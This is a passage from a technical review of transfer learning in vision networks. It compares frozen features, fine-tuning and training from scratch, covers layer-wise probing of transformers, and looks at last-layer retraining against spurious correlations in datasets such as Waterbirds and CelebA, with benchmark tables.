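Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with earlier methods was uneven, because only their network had learned from ImageNet's million labels. Their test on bird species better isolates the effect of the features. They kept an existing system's detector for bird parts and replaced its hand-designed features with frozen ones, and accuracy rose from 51.0% to 65.0%.

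A year later, *CNN Features off-the-shelf* extended the test to tasks further from ImageNet, using a similar network called OverFeat. The scores below are accuracies or average precisions in per cent. The last column gives scores for the same frozen features with several added processing steps.

| Task | Best earlier method without a neural network | Frozen features | Frozen features with extra processing |
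|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in everyday photographs | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people, such as "wears a hat" | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Retrieving holiday photographs of the same scene | 82.2 | 64.2 | 84.3 |
| Retrieving photographs of the same Oxford building | 81.7 | 32.2 | 68.0 |

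Frozen features without the extra processing beat the best earlier method on only two of these seven tasks, although some of the earlier methods used additional information, such as outlines of the flowers. For classification, the extra steps included making 16 cropped, rotated and mirrored versions of each image and adding up the classifier's scores for them. For retrieval, they included compressing the features to 500 numbers and rescaling them. The extra steps improved retrieval most, probably because it relies on raw distances between features.

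These studies showed that frozen features could compete with hand-designed ones, but not how much accuracy was lost by leaving the network unchanged. An early sign of a loss was that a network designed and trained specifically to recognise people's attributes scored 79.0, six points above the best frozen result.

### Three ways of training on twelve datasets

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, measured that loss directly, two years before Kornblith's study of loss functions. They trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet with the same settings and applied each to 12 datasets in three ways. They fitted a linear classifier to the frozen penultimate features, fine-tuned the whole network, and trained the same architecture from random weights. For ResNet-50 the results were:

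| Dataset | Training images | Frozen | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (dishes) | 75,750 | 74.1% | 87.8% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 91.8% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 76.0% | 84.5% | 78.6% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 47,386 | 52.2% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 62.5% | 64.7% | 51.5% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 8,144 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
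| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 6,667 | 58.5% | 86.6% | 79.6% |
| VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 5,011 | 83.5% | 85.7% | 64.9% |
| DTD (textures) | 3,760 | 74.9% | 75.2% | 62.3% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 3,680 | 91.5% | 92.5% | 78.1% |
| Caltech-101 | 3,060 | 92.7% | 91.8% | 65.6% |
| Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | 93.2% | 97.5% | 87.9% |

Across all 16 networks, fine-tuning beat frozen features in 179 of 192 comparisons and beat training from scratch in 189. For ResNet-50, fine-tuning beat frozen features by 32 points on car models and 28 on aircraft, but by only 0.3 on textures, and it did slightly worse than frozen features on Caltech-101.

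Dataset size explains part of this variation. Larger datasets generally gained more from fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. But Cars and Aircraft have the largest gaps despite being fairly small, so the labels used in pretraining must matter too. ImageNet contains 12,455 photographs of cars, more than the Stanford Cars training set, but sorts them into only ten broad classes such as "sports car". Stanford Cars has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. Pretraining never required the network to tell one make of saloon from another, whereas most of the breeds in Oxford Pets are themselves ImageNet classes.

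Kornblith and colleagues also varied the number of labels within a dataset, using the Inception v4 network. With between 47 and 800 images in total, a linear classifier on frozen features did as well as fine-tuning or better. With more images, fine-tuning did better. On the aircraft dataset, even training from scratch matched fine-tuning at 1,600 images, only 16 per class. But they chose the training settings with a large validation set, which someone with 1,600 labels would not have. Since fine-tuning is more sensitive to its settings than a linear classifier, its results with few labels are probably optimistic.

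The source of the pretrained weights also affected accuracy with frozen features. When all 16 networks were trained with the same settings, the correlation between their ImageNet accuracy and their average accuracy with frozen features was 0.99. For publicly released weights, the correlation was 0.37, too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 networks. The released weights came from training recipes that differed in four settings, including label smoothing and dropout. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but in Inception networks they changed accuracy with frozen features as much as switching from the best of the 16 networks to the worst. They affected fine-tuned accuracy much less.

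### What each method costs

Fine-tuning can take over a thousand times as much computation as fitting a linear head on frozen features. In the main experiments, each fine-tuning run took 20,000 steps of 256 images, or 5.12 million forward passes and as many backward passes. Extracting frozen features for Stanford Cars takes one forward pass for each of the 8,144 training images. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning requires about 1,900 times as much computation in the backbone.

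Searching for good settings widens the gap in compute between fine-tuning a network and training a linear classifier on its frozen features. Kornblith and colleagues tried 56 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for fine-tuning, and each needed its own run. They tried 45 penalties for the linear classifier, all on the same stored features.

A run of 20,000 steps is often longer than necessary. In one study, fine-tuning Inception v4 took an average of 1,151 steps to reach 90% of its best odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Training from scratch took 19,531 steps, 17 times as many. Pretraining therefore saves time even when classifying aircraft and cars, where it hardly raises this network's final accuracy.

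After training, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 takes as long to classify an image as a frozen one with a linear head. Freezing the backbone saves time and storage when one system performs many tasks. For twenty tasks, the heads can share a single pass through one frozen backbone for each image, and a ten-class head takes up 82 kB. Fine-tuning a separate network for each task would require twenty passes per image and about 94 MB of storage per network.

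### Choosing features from every layer

Part of the accuracy loss from freezing comes from using only the penultimate layer. In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) asked whether fine-tuning learns any new features or mainly makes better use of those already in earlier layers. Their method uses an approximation based on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little.

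Let h_i be the activation of unit i, let w_ij be the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and let z_j be the total input to unit j. If fine-tuning changes w_ij by a small amount Δw_ij, the network's output F changes by about

h_i × (∂F/∂z_j) × Δw_ij.

Adding up these changes over all the weights gives

F_tuned(x) ≈ F(x) + Σ_i h_i(x) c_i(x), where c_i(x) = Σ_j (∂F/∂z_j) Δw_ij.

If the coefficients c_i were the same for every image, the sum would be a linear head on all the layers' activations, and that head could do what fine-tuning does without changing the backbone. In a real network the coefficients vary from image to image, so the formula makes the idea plausible but does not prove it.

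Head2Toe collects activations from 52 places in ResNet-50, averages them over patches of the image, and rescales each layer's activations to the same overall length. This can produce up to 1.7 million features, far too many for a small dataset. The method therefore first trains a linear head with the penalty

Σ_i √(Σ_j w_ij²),

where w_ij is now the weight from feature i to class j. The penalty tends to shrink all the weights of an unhelpful feature together. Head2Toe then ranks the features by the size of their weights, keeps a small fraction, often a few thousand, and trains a new linear head on those alone. Cross-validation on the training images sets the fraction.

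Evci and colleagues tested this on VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 classification tasks with 1,000 training images each. It covers natural images, specialised images such as medical scans and satellite pictures, and "structured" tasks such as counting objects or judging distances, mostly in computer-generated scenes. The averages below are calculated from their results for ResNet-50.

| Tasks | Linear head on penultimate layer | Head2Toe | Fine-tuning | From scratch |
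|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (7) | 65.2% | 70.5% | 63.0% | 26.9% |
| Specialised (4) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 80.3% | 65.8% |
| Structured (8) | 38.1% | 53.7% | 55.9% | 43.6% |
| All 19 | 57.0% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 42.1% |

The improvement over an ordinary linear head was greatest on tasks unlike ImageNet. On house numbers, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 84.1%, close to the 87.8% from fine-tuning. Tang and de Sa had found that the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 performed very poorly on this task. On cat and dog breeds, accuracy barely changed. Most of the average gain came from access to the earlier layers. A linear head on all the features with an ordinary sparsity penalty averaged 64.6%, and selecting features added just over one percentage point.

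In a separate test, Evci and colleagues added features from a single earlier layer to the penultimate features, choosing the layer that gave the best test accuracy for each task. This scored about one point higher than adding the penultimate features of a second ResNet-50, even though the second network doubles the computation.

A task's distance from ImageNet was measured as the accuracy of a linear head minus that of a network trained from scratch, with lower values indicating a more distant task. Tasks with lower values gained more from the added layer, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a poor linear head makes a task look distant and also leaves more room for improvement.

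Head2Toe needed about 0.6% of the computation and 1% of the storage of fine-tuning. However, it did much worse than fine-tuning at locating a shape in a simple drawing, scoring 64.9% compared with 94.8%. The ordinary linear head scored 40.4%. Training from scratch reached 87.9%, so 1,000 labels were enough to learn the task, but the frozen network did not provide position in a form that a linear head could use well.

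### Satellite images

Pictures taken from above look very different from most ImageNet photographs, yet freezing the backbone sometimes costs nothing on them. Two of the specialised tasks in VTAB-1k are EuroSAT, with ten kinds of land use seen by satellite, and Resisc45, with 45 kinds of scene seen from above. With the same 1,000 labels per task, Evci and colleagues obtained these results for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses an operation called attention to combine information from all of them:

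| Dataset and backbone | Linear head | Head2Toe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, ResNet-50 | 92.4% | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| EuroSAT, vision transformer | 90.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Resisc45, ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| Resisc45, vision transformer | 67.2% | 79.9% | 76.0% |

On Resisc45, fine-tuning beat a linear head by 8.8 points with one backbone but had no advantage with the other, so the gap does not depend on subject matter alone. For the transformer, Head2Toe closed the gap on both datasets without changing the backbone, so the features required were already present in earlier layers.

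By 2026, larger frozen transformers left little room for improvement on EuroSAT. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained linear probes on four kinds of vision transformer, each with 307 million parameters. Probes on the last layer scored 96.5% to 97.7%, and probes at the best location in each network scored 0.8 to 1.9 points higher.

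### Is the last layer the best one?

Recent studies of vision transformers disagree about whether intermediate layers have better features than the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) probed every layer of five models on ImageNet. Accuracy rose all the way to the final layers in four models, one trained with labels and three self-supervised, but peaked in the middle layers of the fifth, AIM. AIM's training is autoregressive, meaning that it learns by predicting an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text word by word. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training causes the peak in the middle.

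Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Perception Encoder* that a model trained without an autoregressive objective can still perform best in its middle layers on some tasks. Their 1.9-billion-parameter transformer learned to match images and videos with captions. A linear head on its frozen features reached 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far above the 76% to 81% of a ResNet-50 trained end to end. But for detecting objects, estimating depth and answering questions about images, intermediate layers were usually much better than the last one. The self-supervised model DINOv2 showed a similar pattern on questions about images. Performance dropped less in the final layers when the task was closer to the model's training objective.

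These findings are compatible, because Skean and colleagues tested only on ImageNet, a classification task close to what many vision models learn. The last layer can be the best one for ImageNet and still be poor for estimating depth. The tunnel effect in convolutional networks can also make the last layer a poor choice for some tasks, though the causes may differ.

Bolya and colleagues also repeated their series of training changes on smaller models. The changes raised object-detection scores from the best layer by almost ten points in total, but scores from the last layer stopped improving after the first change. Better pretraining can therefore improve the features inside a network without improving those at its output. They used a further round of training to move the useful features to the last layer.

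Odonnat and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 15 vision transformers and 18 classification datasets. They also looked inside each transformer block. A block contains an attention step followed by a small two-layer network, and the researchers probed eight points along the way, where earlier studies had usually probed only the block's output. For the models with 307 million parameters, the average results were:

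| Model | Output of last block | Gain from hidden layer of last block | Gain from best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (trained with labels) | 66.0% | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| DINOv2 (self-supervised) | 78.0% | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| DINOv3 (self-supervised) | 79.8% | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |
| AIMv2 (autoregressive) | 79.4% | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |

The hidden layer inside the block's small network was the best point to probe in 65% of combinations of model and dataset, most often in the last block. This layer usually has more activations than the block's output, so some of the gain may come from giving the linear classifier more features.

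The gains in the last column are larger than a user could count on. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best location for each model and dataset by its accuracy on the test images, and they describe the result as an upper bound. A network of 24 blocks offers 192 locations, so the highest score is likely to be partly luck. Someone with a new task would have to choose by validation accuracy and would usually gain less. The middle column is more realistic because it uses one fixed location throughout, although the researchers picked it after seeing the results. That location improved on the last block's output in 64% of cases.

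The figure for the supervised ViT may also overstate the gain in ordinary use. To treat all the models alike, the researchers averaged the features of the image patches and left out the summary token that a supervised ViT normally uses to classify, which could have lowered its baseline.

AIMv2 gained less from earlier features than the supervised ViT did, which makes it unlikely that autoregressive training is the main reason to prefer them. Dataset difficulty predicted the gains better. They were close to zero on flowers and reached 7 points for DINOv3 on rough hand-drawn sketches. Across datasets, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ordinary probe's average error. This correlation is partly automatic, since a probe that is already 99.7% accurate can hardly improve.

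In a smaller experiment, Odonnat and colleagues probed one model's layers before and after fine-tuning. On data that differed greatly from the pretraining data, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers before fine-tuning, but rose steadily to the last layer afterwards. This supports Evci and colleagues' view that much of fine-tuning consists of making existing features available at the output.

### Newer frozen features against older fine-tuned ones

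The studies by Kornblith and colleagues and by Odonnat and colleagues have seven datasets in common, which allows a rough comparison across eight years. The DINOv3 column uses the output of the last block.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, frozen | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | DINOv3, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 74.1% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 84.5% | 92.0% |
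| FGVC Aircraft | 58.5% | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| DTD | 74.9% | 75.2% | 82.7% |
| Oxford Pets | 91.5% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Oxford Flowers | 93.2% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

A linear classifier on frozen DINOv3 features beats full fine-tuning of ResNet-50 on six of the seven datasets. The exception is aircraft models, where even the best location in DINOv3 reaches only 83.0%. The two studies prepared images and calculated some scores differently, so small differences mean little, but the gains on Food-101 and CIFAR-100 are probably too large to be explained this way. DINOv3 is also about 13 times the size of ResNet-50 and learned from far more images, so a fair test of freezing would fine-tune DINOv3 as well. The table still shows that a better backbone can help more than fine-tuning an older one.

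### What an average leaves out

Across Kornblith and colleagues' 12 datasets, ResNet-50 averages 75.9% with frozen features and 75.3% when trained from scratch. Each method does better on six datasets, by margins of up to 29 points for one and 27 for the other. The average is a fair guide for someone who will face many tasks like those in the benchmark, but it is of little use for a single task and would badly mislead someone with 8,000 photographs of cars.

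One unusual task can also change which method scores higher. Fine-tuning beats Head2Toe by 2.2 points on the structured tasks in VTAB-1k, but Head2Toe would lead by 1.8 points without the task of locating a shape in a drawing.

Percentage points are an uneven unit as well. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50 by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 14 on Food-101, but it removed about 61% of the errors on the first and 53% on the second. Kornblith and colleagues therefore averaged

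log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the accuracy. On this scale, equal steps multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor.

Unequal tuning can also bias a comparison. Evci and colleagues tried 24 settings for Head2Toe but only four for fine-tuning, because each fine-tuning run took about 200 times as much compute. This is reasonable for comparing the methods on a fixed compute budget, but it doesn't show how well fine-tuning could have done. One result suggests that four settings were sometimes too few. When they selected features with Head2Toe and then fine-tuned the ResNet-50 backbone as well, accuracy on EuroSAT fell to 11.0%, about chance level for ten classes. Fine-tuning only when it improved validation accuracy avoided this failure and raised the average over all 19 tasks to 68.0%, the best result in the study.

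Overlap with the pretraining data can favour pretrained networks, especially frozen ones. Kornblith and colleagues searched for test images that also appear in ImageNet and found up to 229 among the 10,000 in CIFAR-100. Their best fine-tuned network classified 95.6% of these duplicates correctly and 87.5% of the other images, but the duplicates were so few that they raised its overall score by only 0.2 points. Shared classes probably matter more, as the contrast between pets and cars suggests. Both kinds of overlap are harder to rule out for recent models, which are trained on far larger collections. Odonnat and colleagues note that pretraining collections typically include Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets, so DINOv3's 99.7% on flowers may partly reflect training on the same photographs.

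## Tests on data that differ from the training data

The benchmark scores above come from test images drawn from the same source as the training images, but systems in use often receive different ones. The new images may look different, as when a classifier trained on sketches receives photographs, or they may look familiar but contain a cue that no longer goes with the label as it did during training. Freezing the backbone often helps when the images look different, because training on a narrow dataset cannot degrade the backbone's general features. It helps less when a cue no longer goes with the label, because the frozen features include misleading cues along with useful ones, and the downstream learner may rely on either.

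### Ten shifts between training and test images

After proving a theorem on feature distortion, Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on ten pairs of training and test data. For each pair, they used the same training images to fine-tune a pretrained network and to fit a linear probe to its frozen features. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training source, and kept the images that differed from the training data for the final test.

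| Training images | Shifted test images | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (DomainNet) | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 79.7% | 55.5% | 24.2 |
| ImageNet | Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 70.6% | 52.4% | 18.2 |
| ImageNet | Photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A) | 45.7% | 27.8% | 17.9 |
| ImageNet | Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 46.4% | 40.5% | 5.9 |
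| Satellite images of North America (FMoW) | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 36.6% | 32.0% | 4.6 |
| 17 kinds of animal (Living-17) | Other varieties of the same kinds | 82.2% | 77.8% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another collection (STL) | 85.1% | 82.4% | 2.7 |
| 30 broad categories (Entity-30) | Other members of the same categories | 63.2% | 60.7% | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way (ImageNetV2) | 69.7% | 71.5% | −1.8 |
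| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way (CIFAR-10.1) | 82.7% | 92.3% | −9.6 |

On the shifted images the probe averaged 66.2% and fine-tuning 59.3%. On ordinary test images fine-tuning led, by 85.1% to 82.9%.

Three tests (DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A) account for 87% of the probe's net lead. On five others its lead averages four points, and it loses on the remaining two, whose designers tried to reproduce the original data closely. On DomainNet, unusually, the probe also won on ordinary test images, by 4.9 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images was too small for fine-tuning. Its lead still grew fivefold when the test images changed from sketches to other styles.

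Some of the backbones were ResNet-50s trained by self-supervision, and others came from CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions. None had been trained on ImageNet's labels in the usual way. The four ImageNet tests used a CLIP vision transformer, so two of the three largest gaps come from that model rather than a convolutional network. The probe's advantage may be smaller for a ResNet-50 trained on labels, whose late features can fit a new task poorly, as they did for car models.

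Feature quality also mattered within these experiments. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues replaced their backbone with an older self-supervised one that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then beat the probe on the shifted images, with 71% accuracy against 66%. The newer backbone added 16 points to the probe's accuracy but only 7 to that of fine-tuning.

Training for too long does not explain fine-tuning's lower accuracy on shifted images. Even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen using the shifted test images, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for a probe tuned in the same way.

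Fitting the probe and then fine-tuning from its weights gave the best average accuracy, 85.7% on ordinary images and 68.9% on shifted ones. This combination reached 90.7% on STL, over five points more than either method alone, and 93.5% on CIFAR-10.1. It was clearly worse than plain fine-tuning only on satellite images from the training region, where it scored 51.8% compared with 56.5%. On Living-17 it changed the features less than a tenth as much as plain fine-tuning did, as expected from the theory when the starting head is good.

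### Birds and backgrounds

A harder problem arises when a network can fit the training data using the wrong cue. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) mention networks that detected pneumonia from hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the X-rays. They asked whether a network that relies on such a spurious feature has also learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

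The main example was Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Bird type and background define four groups, with 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images. In the two large groups the background matches the bird, so a classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right, but every image in the two small groups wrong.

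Average accuracy can hide poor performance on one group, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Waterbirds reached an average accuracy of 98.1%, with the groups weighted as in the training data, but a worst-group accuracy of only 74.9%.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network on several versions of the data, then tested it once with normal backgrounds and once with plain grey ones to find out what it had learned about birds.

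| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background was removed, all four networks recognised the birds almost equally well. This included the third network, which was trained without any birds on the wrong background and had done worse than guessing on its worst group. The last row shows that removing a shortcut from the training data may not make a network reliable on ordinary images. The network trained only on grey backgrounds could not learn the shortcut, but ordinary backgrounds still caused it to make errors.

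### Replacing only the head

If the network has already learned the bird features, a new head may be enough to use them. Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network on the biased data as usual, then discard the head and freeze everything below it. They take all the images in the smallest group of a held-out set and an equal number from each of the other groups, so that the background no longer predicts the label. They then train a new linear head on the frozen features of these images, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero. To use more of the data, they repeat this training on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

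The method is called deep feature reweighting, though "last-layer retraining" describes it more plainly. The table compares it with group DRO, which trains every layer and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1% of the images show blond men.

| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
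|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary training, then a new head | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

The new head raised accuracy on the worst group by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Average accuracy on each dataset fell by about four points because the average weights groups by their share of the training data, where the background or gender helps to predict the label. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out set, whereas Group DRO needs them for every training image. Once the features were stored, the researchers could train a head on 1.2 million images within minutes on a single GPU.

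A new head can change the network's decision without any change in the features. On Waterbirds, the score for an image is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", a duck contributes +2 and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the duck as a landbird. If the new head cuts the background's contribution to a third, the total becomes +1 and the network classifies the duck as a waterbird.

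In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained a network small enough to examine unit by unit on strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature was the product of ten entries, the spurious feature was the product of four others, and the two agreed in 90% of the examples. During training, the hidden units separated into two groups, one for each feature. Retraining the head on balanced data worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature even when the two features agreed 99% of the time, but it took longer when the spurious feature was simpler or agreed with the core feature more often. With limited data, this delay left the network less accurate. Such a clean separation may be rarer in a ResNet-50, where a unit can respond to several features at once.

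### How much of the credit belongs to pretraining

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether specialised methods like group DRO produce better features than ordinary training. They retrained the heads of networks trained in both ways. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of the ordinarily trained network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of the group DRO network changed from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points once both networks had new heads. The benefit of these methods therefore came mostly from a better final layer.

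However, the core feature in Waterbirds survived the biased training partly because the network had already learned it from ImageNet, which makes the dataset a weak test of what a network learns from biased data. Izmailov and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a head to the balanced Waterbirds images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the backbone was fine-tuned on Waterbirds. For a large modern convolutional network pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same bird species, accuracy was 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

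Training on the target data mattered more on CelebA, where the best frozen backbone reached 88.3% without such training and 92.2% with it. Networks that started from random weights did much worse than pretrained ones on Waterbirds and satellite images, but only somewhat worse on CelebA.

The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of specialised method. On three of the four image datasets, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after their heads were replaced, and the relation was nearly linear. Izmailov and colleagues found no clear difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers in these tests.

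### When a new head is not enough

Last-layer retraining requires the penultimate layer to encode the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for cases where that feature is missing, using images made by stacking two small pictures. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious feature. The bottom half determined the label and showed either one of two other digits, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They trained a 20-layer ResNet from random weights, so pretraining could not help.

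When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, the network did not use the bottom half and scored 0% on its worst group in all three versions. A new head trained on balanced data still reached high accuracy for the digits and the clothes. It failed for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training images, new heads came close to the best possible accuracy in all three versions. The method therefore fails when the spurious correlation has no exceptions and the core feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one.

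Retraining only the head can also produce just part of the effect of retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues kept a ResNet-50's ImageNet features and trained a new head on the restyled photographs that Geirhos and colleagues had used to discourage reliance on texture. The model's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when every layer was trained on those photographs. When the training set also contained the original photographs, full training raised shape bias to only 34.7%, and the new head achieved most of that smaller increase, reaching 30.6%.

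On chest X-rays, a new head hardly helped. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature was the drain that doctors insert to treat one. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original head already weighted the features well.

Retraining on balanced images also requires someone to know that the background is the problem and to find or label enough birds on unusual backgrounds. If nobody has noticed the spurious feature, such as a hospital's metal token in X-rays, the held-out set will contain the same correlation and the new head will learn it again.

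### Heads on earlier layers

A new head at the penultimate layer cannot recover information that the last few blocks have discarded. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) therefore trained linear heads on all layers of frozen networks. They kept the classes the same and changed the images or the spurious correlations, whereas the studies of the tunnel effect tested features on new classes.

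In the first experiment, the heads were trained on plentiful labelled data from the target distribution. Coloured MNIST contains handwritten digits. In the training data, a digit's colour predicts the label better than the digit itself, but colour is useless at test time. CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C add noise, blur and other damage to small photographs, and MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one spurious feature. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, from using the best earlier layer instead of the penultimate one.

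| Dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100C | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA (worst group) | 6.3 | Not tested |

Earlier layers helped the ResNets far more than they helped the transformers. But the best layer in this comparison was chosen using the test set, so the gains are upper limits. In another comparison, where the layer was chosen without the test set, the gain on MultiCelebA was 3.2 points, from 76.4% to 79.6%. On ordinary Waterbirds, with plenty of balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 94.0% with a head on the seventh of the ResNet-50's eight layers and 93.9% with a head on the penultimate layer.

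Uselis and Oh report larger gains when they trained the heads on 3% or less of the target data: 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. These figures are of limited use to someone with few labels, because Uselis and Oh chose the layer by validating on the other 97% of the target data, and someone with that much labelled data would train the head on it.

Surprisingly, new heads improved worst-group accuracy even when they were trained only on the original biased images. On Waterbirds, the original network scored 74.9% on the worst group, while a new head scored 79.4% on the penultimate layer and 86.7% on the seventh layer. A head on the best earlier layer raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA.

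The experiment still used labelled target images to choose the layer and the other settings. Training a penultimate-layer head directly on those images could give over 90% on Waterbirds. The experiment is more useful as evidence about the layers. The same biased labels produce a much worse classifier at the penultimate layer than one layer earlier, so the last block must make the shortcut easier to use, the core feature harder to use, or both.

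Earlier layers helped only slightly when the test images differed from the training images in style. Heads trained on ImageNet gained about two points on silhouettes and on images with conflicting shape and texture, and less than one point on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, even though the layer was chosen using the test images.

Uselis and Oh looked for an explanation in the distances between features. Let D(A, B) be the average squared distance between the features of images in set A and those in set B, at one layer and within one group, such as blond men. They define the layer's sensitivity as

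|1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|.

If the average squared distance is 10 among training images and 15 between training and test images, the sensitivity is 0.5. If new images of blond men mix evenly with the training images of blond men, the sensitivity is close to zero. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the rare groups had their highest sensitivity at the penultimate layer, probably because the network memorised its few training images from these groups and gave them features that new images from the same groups do not share. A head trained on those features then learns little about the group beyond the memorised images.

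The penultimate layer may still be the right choice for images like the training data. In a ResNet-18 tested on coloured MNIST, the last layer was the most accurate for ordinary test images and the sixth layer was the most accurate for shifted ones.

### Where a shortcut sits

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that shortcuts do not form in a particular block that an engineer could cut off. They trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean data, such as birds on random backgrounds, and the other on skewed data, in which they had replaced 127 of every 128 images with a version whose background matched the bird. They also trained hybrids, which shared their first few blocks with one network while the remaining blocks learned from the other's data. Training all the networks at the same time let the blocks adjust to each other.

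Two differences in error, both measured on clean test images, describe what the first i blocks contribute:

encoding = error of the skewed network − error with clean first blocks and the rest trained on skewed data

forgetting = error with skewed first blocks and the rest trained on clean data − error of the clean network.

Encoding shows how far the early blocks lead later ones to use the shortcut. Forgetting shows how much of the core feature the early blocks have put beyond the reach of later ones. Dividing by the total increase in error turns both into percentages. For a ResNet-18 fine-tuned from ImageNet on Waterbirds, each block added the following shares:

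| Block | Encoding of the spurious feature | Forgetting of the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Second block | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| Third block | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| Fourth block | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Fifth block | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| Linear head | 0.4% | 67.0% |

Encoding builds up through the whole backbone, while forgetting happens almost entirely in the fifth block and the head. The same order held for the other networks, two convolutional and one transformer, and for the other datasets. The head accounted for 67% to 88% of forgetting in every case with this level of skew. Where encoding happened depended on the shortcut. A small transformer encoded a digit stamped in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs mostly in its second and third blocks. Most encoding of gender in CelebA happened in the last block before the head.

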